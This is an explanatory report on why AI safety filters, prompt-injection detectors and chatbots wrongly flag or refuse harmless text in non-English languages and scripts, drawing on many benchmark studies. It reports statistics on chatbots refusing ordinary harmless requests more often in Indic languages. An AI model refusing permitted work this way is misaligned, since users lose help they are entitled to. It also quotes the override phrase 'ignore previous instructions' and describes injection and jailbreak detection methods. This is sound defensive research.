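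*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (October 2026) measured chatbots' refusals without a guard model. Its harmless prompts were 200 ordinary instructions, available in English and five Indic languages, each with its own script. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each chatbot refused when the researchers told it only that it was a helpful assistant.

| Chatbot | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada |
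|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| Sarvam-M | 1.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The average refusal rate is 6.9% across the Indic languages and 1.6% in English. Sarvam-M, a model that an Indian company adapted for Indic languages, shows the same pattern as the others. These prompts are everyday requests, unlike those in PolyGuardPrompts, so the rates may be closer to what users experience. All four models are fairly small by current standards, and the larger chatbots that most people use may refuse less often.

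The reason for the extra refusals differs between models. Gemma refused more harmless and more harmful prompts in Kannada than in English (93.0% of harmful prompts, compared with 71.9%), so it was more cautious in general. Qwen3 refused more harmless prompts in Kannada but fewer harmful ones (63.8%, compared with 80.9% in English), so it was worse at telling them apart.

The table may overcount refusals. A language model judged the responses and counted any that gave no substantive help as refusals. A native speaker disagreed with 68 of the 320 Telugu judgements checked, and in every case thought the chatbot had complied, so the true Telugu rates are probably lower. Leaving Telugu out reduces the Indic average only to about 6.4%, so misjudged Telugu responses don't explain most of the gap.

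A chatbot may also give no useful help because it has misunderstood the question. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in English and seven African languages, with a separate label, "Deflected", for responses that neither refuse nor answer the request. GPT-4o refused 79.0% of harmful prompts in English and an average of 60.7% in the African languages, while deflected responses rose from 4.5% to 15.8%. A judge with only two labels might have counted those deflections as refusals, which would have made GPT-4o look nearly as cautious in the African languages as in English.

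The same confusion could inflate the refusal rates for harmless Indic prompts. If so, the chatbot would need to understand Kannada better, because making it less cautious would still produce useless answers. TukaBench includes 100 harmless prompts in each language for this purpose, such as a request for a guide to getting "an edge in online exams". However, Amharic is the only one of its seven African languages with a non-Latin script, so an average over all seven is weak evidence about the effect of script.

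Akinode and colleagues also found that the labels a language model gave the responses matched human reviewers' labels less often in languages with fewer resources and in less commonly supported scripts, so automatic judging is least reliable in some of the languages where developers most need it.

The wording of a test can change the result too. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, telling the chatbots that they were in a safety evaluation raised refusals of harmless prompts from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indic languages, but by only 1.1 percentage points in English. The gap between the Indic languages and English grew from about 5 points to almost 9. A developer who mentions a safety test in the prompt would therefore overestimate how much worse the chatbot treats Indic speakers in normal use.

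## Do prompt-injection detectors raise more false alarms outside English?

The few studies that report false positives by language have conflicting results. One filter flagged harmless Arabic prompts about twice as often as English ones, while another flagged Arabic prompts much less often than English ones. The largest test on web pages covers more than 70 languages but reports only one false-positive rate for all of them combined.

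### Why harmless instructions set off a detector

A learned injection detector is usually a small language model with an extra layer on top. The model splits text into tokens and turns them into a list of numbers, which the extra layer converts into a score. Developers train the detector on labelled attacks and harmless prompts, and it learns whatever features separate the two groups. Many English attacks contain the phrase "ignore previous instructions", so the detector can learn to treat the word "ignore" alone as a sign of an attack.

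Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found this shortcut in a detector from Protect AI. It classified "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an attack and gave "ignore" far more weight than any other word. To measure the problem, they used word frequencies to pick 113 words more typical of attacks than of harmless text. A language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each with one, two or three of these words. Each of the four open detectors they tested wrongly flagged at least 40% of this set, called NotInject. The set includes some Chinese and Russian, but these rates combine all languages.

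Li and Liu also fed their own trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token the detector labels as one reveals a bias. A developer could run the same check on a multilingual detector, without collecting any text, to see whether it labels single Thai or Devanagari tokens as attacks.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors on 1,472 harmless English prompts, mostly about security, system prompts or AI behaviour. They took 872 from public collections and wrote the other 600 themselves. They also reformatted some of these prompts, for example by wrapping them in JSON, a common data format, or adding an opening that looks like a system prompt. The table shows four ready-made detectors at their default settings. The last two are designed for more than catching injections.

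| Detector | Ordinary attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Reformatted harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's DeBERTa model | 85.8% | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 80.4% | 100% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 | 36.9% | 15.2% | 33.2% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 18.0% | 22.2% |

Shire and Kim trained three more detectors. The best flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31.4% of the 872 harmless security prompts from public collections. Raising the threshold wouldn't have helped much, because in one training run about a third of all the harmless security prompts scored 0.9 or more. Adding similar harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false positives on the prompts Shire and Kim had written, but left many on those from public collections. Because this fix didn't carry over well from one set of English prompts to another,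 developers shouldn't expect it to work for Thai.

The keyword shortcut could raise or lower error rates outside English. A detector that has learned to react to "ignore" may not react to the Tamil word for it, and would then raise fewer false alarms in Tamil. But if its training data contains little Tamil, the detector may also score Tamil text unpredictably. Only tests in each language can show which effect is stronger.

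### One rate for more than 70 languages

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the largest of these tests from web pages that a commercial browser agent had read. They kept each injection word for word and rewrote the rest of the page in the same language to protect privacy. Each attacked page has a copy without the injection, so the detector can't separate the two groups by topic or layout. The false-positive rate is measured on pages full of ordinary instructions such as "Sign in" and "Read more".

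Sixteen general-purpose and specialised models judged 9,175 pairs of pages. Of the models given a written prompt, GPT-6 Astra had the best combined score (F1). It flagged 13.82–15.10% of the clean pages, depending on the input format. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 3.77–4.84% but had a lower F1. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged more than two thirds, although the prompt instructed every model to prefer a "safe" verdict unless malicious intent was clear.

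The researchers also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, which flagged 1.35% of clean pages in HTML and 7.40% in Markdown, a simpler text format. They then placed it in front of a browser agent, where it replaced each flagged page with a notice. It blocked 6.93% of clean pages, and the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 97.85% to 91.21%. A false alarm of this kind usually makes the agent fail the user's task.

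Chen and colleagues publish the number of pages in each language but no false positive rate by language. The table gives a selection of these counts, and a page with text in two languages counts under both. The last column follows from the published counts. For example, only 18 injections contain any Hindi, so at least 347 of the 365 Hindi pages must have an injection with no Hindi.

| Language | Pages in test | Pages in full set | Injections in this language | Pages whose injection has none of this language |
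|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,206 | 29,999 | 34,457 | Unknown |
| Russian | 748 | 3,210 | 708 | At least 78% |
| Spanish | 557 | 2,338 | 1,475 | At least 37% |
| Chinese | 347 | 1,486 | 340 | At least 77% |
| French | 252 | 1,180 | 734 | At least 38% |
| Japanese | 199 | 840 | 85 | At least 90% |
| Korean | 172 | 768 | 75 | At least 90% |
| Arabic | 93 | 430 | 68 | At least 84% |
| Hindi | 82 | 365 | 18 | At least 95% |
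| Thai | 28 | 104 | 22 | At least 79% |
| Persian | 14 | 64 | 14 | At least 78% |
| Bengali | 13 | 39 | 0 | 100% |
| Khmer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Lao | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The overall rates mostly reflect English pages. BrowseSafe-Guard's 1.35% false-alarm rate means it flagged about 124 of the 9,175 clean pages. The test has 120 pages in Arabic, Persian and Bengali combined, so the detector could have flagged all of them and still had the same overall rate. That is very unlikely, but the published figure doesn't rule it out. The test has enough Russian and Chinese pages to give useful rates for those languages, which the researchers could calculate from their existing results.

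The researchers' choice of pages may also hide a language gap. They had a language model check that each clean page looked harmless, and removed pairs that kept failing their checks. If the model misjudged harmless Burmese pages more often, the check would have removed some of the pages that best showed the gap.

The pages the researchers rejected earlier may be more informative. The browser agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, and pattern-matching rules supplied most of the rest of a pool of 1.15 million. After removing duplicates, the researchers had three models vote on whether each page contained a working injection, and only 58,036 passed. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, the vote confirmed at most about 11% of its distinct flagged pages. Some of the others may have contained real attacks the models missed, but most were probably false alarms in everyday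 browsing. Counting them by language, and comparing those counts with the number of pages the agent read in each language, would give a good estimate of each language's FPR on real traffic.

### Could English text on a Hindi page become a warning sign?

In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because the injection is in English and the page isn't. A detector trained on these pages could learn that a block of English inside Hindi text is itself a sign of an attack, though Chen and colleagues didn't test for this.

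Every Hindi page appears once with an attack and once without, so BrowseSafe-Guard gains nothing by treating Devanagari as dangerous, the way an early version of HaloGuard treated Chinese. But this pairing may encourage a different shortcut. The two copies differ only in the injection, which on at least 95% of Hindi pages contains no Hindi, and training also rewards the detector for scoring the attacked copy higher than the clean one. On many Hindi pages, it could do this by reacting to the extra English, without learning what the English means.

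The detector would be less likely to learn this shortcut from French pages, because many of their injections are in French. If the shortcut exists, it could therefore cause more false alarms in Hindi, Japanese and Korean than in French or Spanish. The harmless pages most at risk would be those with a long passage of English, such as a Korean programming tutorial that quotes an English manual, or a Bengali shop's page with its returns policy left in English.

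Many non-English web pages contain English menus, brand names and code. The clean copies keep this text, so the detector also sees harmless English during training, which offers some protection against false alarms. A researcher could test whether this is enough by adding a harmless English paragraph to clean Hindi pages and a Hindi translation of it to a second set of copies. If the detector flagged the first set more often, the language mismatch would be the likely reason.

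Long pages could also trigger more false alarms in scripts that need more tokens for the same content. BrowseSafe-Guard reads a page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest score from any window. More tokens mean more windows, and each window is another chance for a false alarm. If each window independently had a 0.1% chance of a false flag, a page with 10 windows would have about a 1% chance and one with 30 windows about 3%. No published result shows whether this happens in practice.

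### Arabic and Hindi after translation

A detector can avoid unfamiliar scripts by translating every prompt into English first. *Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that does this and then combines three signals: the prompt's similarity to known attacks and harmless examples, a trained classifier's output, and a general language model's assessment of whether the text fits the label "harmful". The paper reports false-positive rates for five languages, with a different selection for each chatbot the filter protects.

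| Chatbot | English | French | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 1.0% | | 1.5% | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.6% | 1.2% | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 1.1% | | 1.4% | 2.0% | |
| Gemini Flash | | | 0.9% | | 2.1% |

The Arabic rate is nearly twice the English rate in both rows that include Arabic. The Hindi rate is the highest in the table, but there is no English rate for the same chatbot to compare it with.

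Hasan and colleagues don't report how many harmless prompts they used to calculate any of these rates, so we can't tell whether the differences are due to chance. If they used 200 in each language, the Mistral row would represent about two false positives in English and four in Arabic, which is no evidence of a gap. If they used 10,000, it would represent about 110 and 200, which is strong evidence.

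The English rate also ranges from 0.6% to 1.1% depending on the chatbot, even though a filter that checks prompts before the chatbot sees them should give the same result for every chatbot. The researchers may have used different prompts for each one. If so, the rate can differ by half a percentage point without any change of language, and the gap between Arabic and English is only a little larger than that.

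The main English result, a false-positive figure of about 0.03%, has a similar problem. The filter made seven false positives in a test with 24,145 harmful prompts, and 7 divided by 24,145 is 0.03%. That calculation divides by the number of harmful prompts instead of harmless ones, so the figure isn't a false-positive rate.

Even if the 2.0% rate for Arabic were reliable, it would measure the translator and the English detector together, not how a detector that reads Arabic directly would perform. Hasan and colleagues also warn that translation may lose meaning in languages with little digital text. The method is therefore least certain for those languages, for which developers also have the fewest alternatives.

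### Comparing Russian, Chinese and Arabic with English attacks

In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that needs neither translation nor training. It uses a fixed list, or codebook, of 13,811 English attack prompts. A multilingual model converts each attack and each new prompt into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. The filter blocks a new prompt if its similarity to the closest attack on the list is above a threshold.

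The researchers translated harmless and harmful English prompts into three languages, once with Google Translate and once with a smaller open model. The table shows the results for one of their four test sets.

| Language | Harmless flagged (Google) | Attacks caught (Google) | Harmless flagged (open model) | Attacks caught (open model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, untranslated | 80.1% | 98.1% | 80.1% | 98.1% |
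| Russian | 55.5% | 90.8% | 43.9% | 81.6% |
| Chinese | 52.4% | 88.6% | 37.9% | 78.0% |
| Arabic | 45.8% | 83.5% | 29.0% | 69.9% |

English has by far the highest false-positive rate. English prompts are more similar to the filter's list of English attacks than their Arabic translations are, so at the same threshold the filter flags more English prompts, both harmless and malicious. Changing only the translator shifts the Arabic rate by 17 percentage points. Results on machine-translated prompts therefore depend on the translator as well as the filter, and text by native Arabic writers could give a different rate.

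Setting a separate threshold for each language removes most of the gap. On the same test set, thresholds of 0.79 for English and 0.74 for Arabic (Google) give false positive rates of 1.3% and 1.7%. At those thresholds, the filter catches only 27.2% of attacks in English and 24.3% in Arabic, so it isn't much use in either language.

Alanova and colleagues also propose a single threshold of 0.66 for every language, intended to keep the FPR near 1%, but their own results show that it doesn't on this test set. Judging by the FPRs at nearby thresholds, the rates for the open model's translations are almost exactly what a threshold of 0.66 would produce. The same threshold would then explain the 80.1% in English. On another of their test sets, a threshold of 0.60 keeps the English FPR at or below 0.4%, so 0.66 would work well there.

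### Bangla, and scores that reward flagging everything

*MIPIAD* (Muhtadi and Tazwar, 2026) tested detectors on English and machine-translated Bangla (Bengali), with instructions hidden in emails, tables, questions, abstracts and code. It used different types of attack for training and testing. The paper reports the gap between each detector's F1 scores in the two languages, but no false-positive rate for either language.

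Their results do allow an estimate of the false positive rate (FPR) for both languages together. The test includes up to 2,000 attacks for each of five tasks, or 10,000 in total. One detector, an English-only DeBERTa model, caught every attack, and 71.43% of its flags were correct. Its overall accuracy was also 71.43%, which is possible only if it flagged every text in the test. Attacks must therefore make up 71.43% of the test, leaving about 4,000 harmless texts. The other detectors' FPRs can then be calculated from their published scores.

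| Detector | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks missed | F1 difference between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-only DeBERTa | 100% | 0% | 0.2 points |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 93% | 1.4% | 0.1 points |
| mBERT | 62% | 5.4% | 0.4 points |
| XLPID, the researchers' neural model | 53% | 2.1% | 6.8 points |
| XLPID combined with word statistics | 11% | 10.9% | 5.2 points |
| Stacking ensemble | 8% | 29.8% | 0.5 points |

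The detectors in the first two rows treat English and Bangla almost identically because they flag nearly everything in both. Muhtadi and Tazwar warn that their measure of equality gives a perfect score to a model that fails equally in each language. A developer who chose the detector with the smallest difference between languages would block almost all harmless text in both. XLPID with word statistics has a much lower false positive rate but a 5.2-point difference between the languages, which could come from missed attacks, false positives or both.

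Accuracy figures can be just as hard to interpret. *GenTel-Safe* (2024) tested detectors on attacks that try to make a chatbot reveal its instructions. In English, where half the prompts were harmless, Meta's original Prompt Guard caught every attack, but its accuracy was only 50.28%, which implies that it also flagged about 99% of the harmless prompts. After translation, its accuracy was 71.04% in Japanese and 44.53% in German. If half of the Japanese prompts were also harmless, the model flagged at most 58% of the harmless ones, well below the English rate. If the translated test contained only attacks, the model missed 29% of the Japanese ones, and the test did not measure false positives.

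The clearest evidence of more false alarms outside English comes from phishing detection, a related task. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three general-purpose models on 170 legitimate emails and nine phishing attempts per language, in English and in Bangla, Chinese and Hindi translation.

| Model | FPR in English | Average FPR in Bangla, Chinese and Hindi |
|---|---|---|
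| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 43.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did worst in Bangla, where it flagged 30.6% of legitimate emails. The published percentages correspond to 4 of the 170 legitimate emails in English and 52 in Bangla, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The model also caught all nine phishing emails in Bangla and eight in English, so it was more likely to flag Bangla emails in general.

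The result may not apply to injection detectors, though. Awkward wording is a sign of phishing, and translated emails often read awkwardly, so the models may have reacted to the translation rather than the language. Legitimate emails written by Bangla speakers would be a fairer test. All three models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently.

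## Is the script itself the cause?

The script itself is the cause when a filter uses rules that look for particular characters. For filters that learn from examples, the script usually matters because of what the training data contain, or lack, in that script. The best evidence comes from tests that use the same sentence written in two scripts.

Comparisons between languages can't settle the question. Hindi differs from English in its letters, but also in how much labelled text exists and in how well translators handle the test prompts. Four explanations compete, and each predicts something different:

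| Explanation | How it causes a false positive | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling collision | A rule forbids a character that correct spelling needs | Deleting the character removes the flag, whatever the text means |
| Script shortcut | The training data contain a script mostly in harmful examples, so the letters alone raise the score | Trivially harmless text in that script scores high, and adding harmless training examples in it lowers the scores |
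| Data shortage | The model has too few examples to tell harmless text from harmful | Accuracy also falls in Latin-script languages with little data |
| Shifted scores | The model ranks texts correctly, but all its scores run higher in one language | A separate threshold for that language brings its error rates back into line |

The explanations can combine, because a shortage of data may affect only one written form of a language. For example, a developer may have plenty of Hindi data in Devanagari but almost none in Latin letters.

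### The same Bangla prompts in three forms

Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test so far in *BanglaShield*, which holds the language fixed. They took 2,049 prompts in Bangla script and made two more versions of each. For the romanised version, a language model rewrote the prompt in Latin letters. For the code-mixed version, a program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones, mixing Bangla script with Latin, Devanagari or Arabic. Three guard models and six general-purpose language models then classified every version.

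Of the 2,049 prompts, 698 are harmless. The table shows the percentage of these that each system flagged. The 95% intervals in brackets are calculated from the published rates and the number of prompts.

| System | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.0 (0.5–2.1) | 1.0 (0.5–2.1) | 19.8 (17.0–22.9) |
| PolyGuard | 2.3 (1.4–3.7) | 2.4 (1.5–3.9) | 5.6 (4.1–7.5) |
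| IndicGuard | 10.6 (8.5–13.1) | 9.9 (7.9–12.3) | 4.7 (3.4–6.6) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.4 (0.1–1.3) | 1.4 (0.8–2.6) | 0.4 (0.1–1.3) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.6 (0.2–1.5) | 4.3 (3.0–6.1) | 3.7 (2.6–5.4) |
| Command A+ | 0.6 (0.2–1.5) | 0.7 (0.3–1.7) | 0.7 (0.3–1.7) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.7 (0.3–1.7) | 1.4 (0.8–2.6) | 1.9 (1.1–3.2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.1 (0.6–2.2) | 2.0 (1.2–3.3) | 2.1 (1.3–3.5) |
| TigerLLM | 1.4 (0.8–2.6) | 3.7 (2.6–5.4) | 2.6 (1.6–4.0) |

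Seven of the nine systems flagged more harmless prompts in Latin letters than in Bangla script, the opposite of what a bias against non-Latin letters would produce. Gemma 4 flagged the same number in both. Only IndicGuard flagged Bangla script more often, at about twice its romanised rate. The differences for the three guard models and Llama 4 Maverick are too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the small differences for the other systems.

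Mixing scripts within a prompt barely changed the guard models' false positives. It made the general-purpose models slightly less accurate overall, by a similar amount whether the inserted words were in Latin, Devanagari or Arabic letters.

The harmless prompts are unusually easy, though. Kabir and colleagues built 576 of the 698 from product reviews, using ten templates that produce questions such as "Dissatisfied with the overall durability. How should I ask the seller for help?" Prompts from the same template resemble one another, so the intervals are too narrow. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 138 romanised prompts, and at least 16 of those must have been built from product reviews, because only 122 of the harmless prompts were not. One or two templates could account for much of the increase.

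The researchers also trained their own classifier, called BanglaShield. They don't give its false-positive rate, but its other scores imply rates of about 2.4% in Bangla script and 3.4% in romanised text. It classified every complaint correctly, so all its false positives fell on the other 122 prompts, where the rates are about 14% and 19%. The complaints evidently lower the overall rates, which should be higher for a chatbot that receives more varied questions.

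### What romanisation did to the guard models

The guard models' results on harmful prompts help separate the explanations. Llama Guard 3 flagged more romanised prompts, both harmful and harmless, so the share of harmful prompts it missed fell slightly, from 57.3% to 51.8%. IndicGuard flagged fewer of both, and the share of harmful prompts it missed rose from 30.3% to 62.9%. PolyGuard's false positives more than doubled, and it also missed more harmful prompts, up from 32.7% to 60.4%.

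Shifted scores can't explain PolyGuard's result. With a higher threshold, it would miss even more harmful prompts, and with a lower one, it would flag even more harmless prompts. The differences between the three models also show that unfamiliar writing doesn't always cause false positives. A model that can't interpret a text may flag it or pass it, depending on how its developers trained it.

Kabir and colleagues then tested whether training data in the right written form would help. They trained each version of their classifier on a single form and tested it on all three. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to four labels, from "Safe" to "Severe".

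| Trained on | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Code-mixed only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanised only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three forms | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

The score dropped from 87.2 to 39.4 because the classifier lacked examples in Latin letters. A shortage of Bangla safety data can't explain the drop, since the language, prompts and labels were the same throughout. A classifier trained only on romanised Bangla likewise did badly on Bangla script. Training on all three forms fixed most of the problem. It also tripled the number of examples, but the score in Bangla script rose by only 0.6 points, so the extra volume alone did little.

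These scores combine false positives with missed harm, so the experiment doesn't show how much each training set changed the false-positive rate. Kabir and colleagues also produced the romanised prompts automatically and didn't check them by hand. People spell romanised Bangla in many ways, so real messages might be harder for a filter than these prompts.

### Hindi, Chinese, Urdu and Serbian

A similar test in Hindi and Chinese used only harmful requests. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave four older commercial models harmful requests, each with a web address, and recorded whether the models opened the page. The models opened it for 43.4% of requests in Devanagari and 69.7% of the same requests in romanised Hindi. In Chinese, the figures were 43.9% for characters and 74.4% for Pinyin, the standard Latin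 spelling.

The models therefore stopped more requests in the original scripts. They didn't turn away more harmless requests, as we would expect if the scripts themselves had triggered the refusals. When the request was simply to summarise the page, the models opened it 94.7% of the time in Hindi, 96.1% in Chinese and 95.5% in English. Nawal and colleagues didn't romanise the harmless requests, so their study can't confirm the increase in false positives that most systems showed in Bangla.

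Romanised text also causes problems outside safety filtering. In *Script Gap* (2025), models that sorted health messages in Indian languages by urgency were more likely to label the romanised ones "Insufficient Information". The messages contained the same facts in both scripts, but the models seem to have extracted fewer of them from the romanised versions.

The evidence for Urdu is weaker because the available study changed the language along with the script. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) asked five models to label Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then to label English translations of them. Depending on the model, 15.9–31.6% of labels changed. The models labelled 2.4–9.9% of texts normal in Urdu but hateful or offensive in English, which the researchers call "missed in Urdu". The calculation doesn't use the human labels, so if a clumsy translation makes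 a harmless post sound offensive and a model flags it, the post counts as missed even though the Urdu label was correct.

The choice of translator also matters. In a sample of 125 texts, 12.0–15.2% of labels changed with Google Translate and 19.2–24.8% with an open translation model. Kara-Isitt and colleagues attribute the missed texts to the script, but their design can't separate the script's effect from that of the language or the translation. The romanised Urdu they included doesn't solve this, because it consists of different posts from a different collection.

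Serbian would be the best language for a direct test, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a simple program can convert one to the other without loss. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the internal features that Google's Gemma models activate when they process the same 30 sentences in each script. The two versions share no tokens but activated many of the same features, with an average overlap of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Rewording a sentence in the same script changed the features more than changing the script did.

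In the largest model, the overlap rose to 0.65. A filter built on a large model should therefore be able to apply much of what it learns in one script to the other. But the overlap is incomplete, and a filter trained on unbalanced data could still pick up on the features that differ. *Synthetic Dataset Creation and Fine-Tuning of Transformer Models for Question Answering* (2024) found that older, smaller models answered Serbian questions better in Latin script than in Cyrillic, mainly, it concluded, because their original training data contained little Cyrillic text.

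Nobody seems to have tested a safety filter on the same harmless Serbian messages in Cyrillic and Latin script, or on the same harmless Arabic messages in Arabic and Latin letters. The Serbian test would be easy, because a developer could convert a thousand ordinary messages automatically and count how many the filter flags in only one script.

### Does tokenisation matter?

Models often need more tokens for a sentence in a non-Latin script than for its English translation. This could make a filter less accurate, but there is no good evidence that it causes false positives. The nearest result is in *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), where models complied less often with harmless texts inside attack-like instructions after the text was romanised. The effect correlated only weakly with how the text was encoded. *The Token Tax* (2025) notes that languages that split into many tokens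 also tend to have little training data, so a correlation with token counts may reflect the lack of data instead.

### A method from educational testing

A student's exam result depends on the student's ability and on how hard the questions are. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the two separately. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) applied it to chatbots. Chatbots replace the students, harmful prompts replace the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

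The researchers used 315 prompts in ten languages. They tested 16 models, most of them at several settings for randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, for a total of 1.9 million responses. The statistical model has this form:

P(safe) = σ(*a* × [(ability + model's adjustment for the language) − (prompt difficulty + language difficulty + extra difficulty of this prompt in this language)])

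The function σ converts any number into a probability, and *a* measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Suppose *a* is 1, a model's ability is 2, and a prompt's difficulty in English is 0. The chance of a safe response in English is then 88%. If another language adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt, the chance falls to 82%. If this prompt is a further 1.5 harder in that language, perhaps because of a bad translation, the chance falls to 50%.

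A general difficulty with a language could be mistaken for difficulties with many separate prompts. To distinguish the two, Zhang and colleagues fixed the scale using 40 prompts that behaved similarly in every language.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including every version of Grok and DeepSeek. Grok's non-reasoning versions gave unsafe responses to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali. Misunderstanding explains little of this gap, because only about 2% of Grok's responses in the low-resource languages showed that the model hadn't understood the prompt.

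The difficulties with particular prompts don't follow script either. After allowing for each language's overall difficulty, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. Both languages use Latin letters in everyday writing. The figure was 17–27% for the other seven languages, five of which (Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Korean and Thai) have non-Latin scripts. This pattern fits a shortage of data much better than an effect of script, although ten languages are too few to rule out a small effect of script, and the statistical model has no term for it.

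Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these prompt-specific difficulties, but a few serious mistranslations had large effects. In the Bengali version of one prompt, "hot-wire a car" became "heat a car". A similar mistake could make a harmless test prompt sound dangerous, so a few bad translations could noticeably inflate the false-positive rate in a small test.

The study measures missed harm and doesn't directly measure whether a model refuses too much. A chatbot that refused everything would get the highest possible ability score. Grok's better result in Bengali could mean that it recognises harm better in Bengali, or that it refuses more requests of all kinds.

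Some of the prompts could help answer this. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to rate the English wording of the 315 prompts, and it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless. One is a question about how to prevent criminals from using the writer's credit card details. The 61 configurations produced 27,450 responses to those prompts in each language. Counting the refusals would give a rough comparison of false refusals across ten languages, without new prompts.

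### Which explanation fits which filter?

Invisible-character checks produce false positives because the normal spelling of some languages uses the characters they flag. A Persian sentence written in Latin letters loses its ZWNJs and passes the check with its meaning unchanged. Similarly, a rule against mixed scripts blocks "Google에서" but would allow it if the Korean ending were in Latin letters. The script is a direct cause of these errors, and more training data would not fix them. Developers should still look at specific characters rather than the script as a whole, since emoji in English text can also contain invisible joiners.

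Word lists also depend directly on script, but a change of script usually makes them miss things, as happened with romanised Hindi.

The early version of HaloGuard that flagged the Chinese sentence about the weather is the only well-documented case of a filter learning from examples to treat a script as a sign of harm. The released version's false-positive rate for Arabic is within a percentage point of its rate for English, so it can't be treating all non-Latin text as suspicious.

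The high false-positive rates in Hindi and Thai remain unexplained. HaloGuard may have learned to treat Devanagari and Thai letters as signs of harm, or it may handle the two languages badly for some other reason. Astroware AI could test this by running the same harmless Hindi prompts in Latin letters, and harmless Marathi prompts in Devanagari. If the letters are the cause, the rate should fall for romanised Hindi and be high for Marathi. A rise for romanised Hindi wouldn't rule out Devanagari as a cause, because romanisation can itself cause false positives, as it did for Llama Guard 3 in Bangla.

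Shifted scores fit the German results from Perspective API best, since German uses the Latin script and has plenty of data. They also fit the results from the filter that compared prompts with a list of English attacks, where separate thresholds removed most of the language gap.

For most other toxicity classifiers and guard models, poor results mainly reflect missing training data rather than the script itself. In the HateCheck tests, two guard models did well in Mandarin, which uses a non-Latin script, but badly in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script. The BanglaShield training experiment also suggests that developers need data for each written form people use, because training on examples in one script may do little to improve results in another.

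Learned injection detectors probably follow the same pattern, but no published test has given one the same harmless text in two scripts.

Converting the Bangla prompts to Latin letters before filtering them would have raised Llama Guard 3's false-positive rate from 1.0% to 19.8% and more than doubled PolyGuard's. It would have lowered IndicGuard's, but only by making the model miss about twice as many harmful prompts.

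## How can a check separate legitimate invisible characters from hidden text?

A check can compare each invisible character with the characters around it. ZWNJ is a normal part of spelling between two Persian letters that would otherwise join, but it has no ordinary purpose between the "g" and "n" of "ignore". Script experts worked out most of these rules years ago for internet domain names, where an invisible character could make a fraudulent name look identical to a real one, but the rules need some changes to work for prose.

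### The domain-name rules for joiners

*IDNA Code Points* (Faltstrom, 2010), an internet standard also known as RFC 5892, sets out which characters a domain name may contain. An appendix has a separate rule for each joiner. Both rules reject the joiner by default and then list exceptions.

ZWJ is allowed only immediately after a virama, the vowel-cancelling sign of South Asian scripts. Software can test this without a list for each script, because Unicode gives viramas a shared property value. In ශ්‍රී ("Sri"), the ZWJ follows the Sinhala virama, so the word passes.

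ZWNJ may also appear after a virama. Its other exception is a position between two letters that would join without it. To find these positions, software uses a Unicode property called the joining type:

| Joining type | Behaviour | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-joining (D) | Joins the letters before and after | ی, خ, ه |
| Right-joining (R) | Joins only the letter before | ا, د, ر |
| Left-joining (L) | Joins only the letter after | None in Arabic script |
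| Join-causing (C) | Makes neighbouring letters join | ZWJ |
| Non-joining (U) | Joins nothing | Latin letters, ZWNJ |
| Transparent (T) | Has no effect, so letters join across it | Arabic vowel marks |

Arabic runs from right to left, so a right-joining letter connects to the letter before it and never to the one after. The rule accepts ZWNJ in this pattern, where the asterisk means "any number, including none":

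(L or D) T* ZWNJ T* (R or D)

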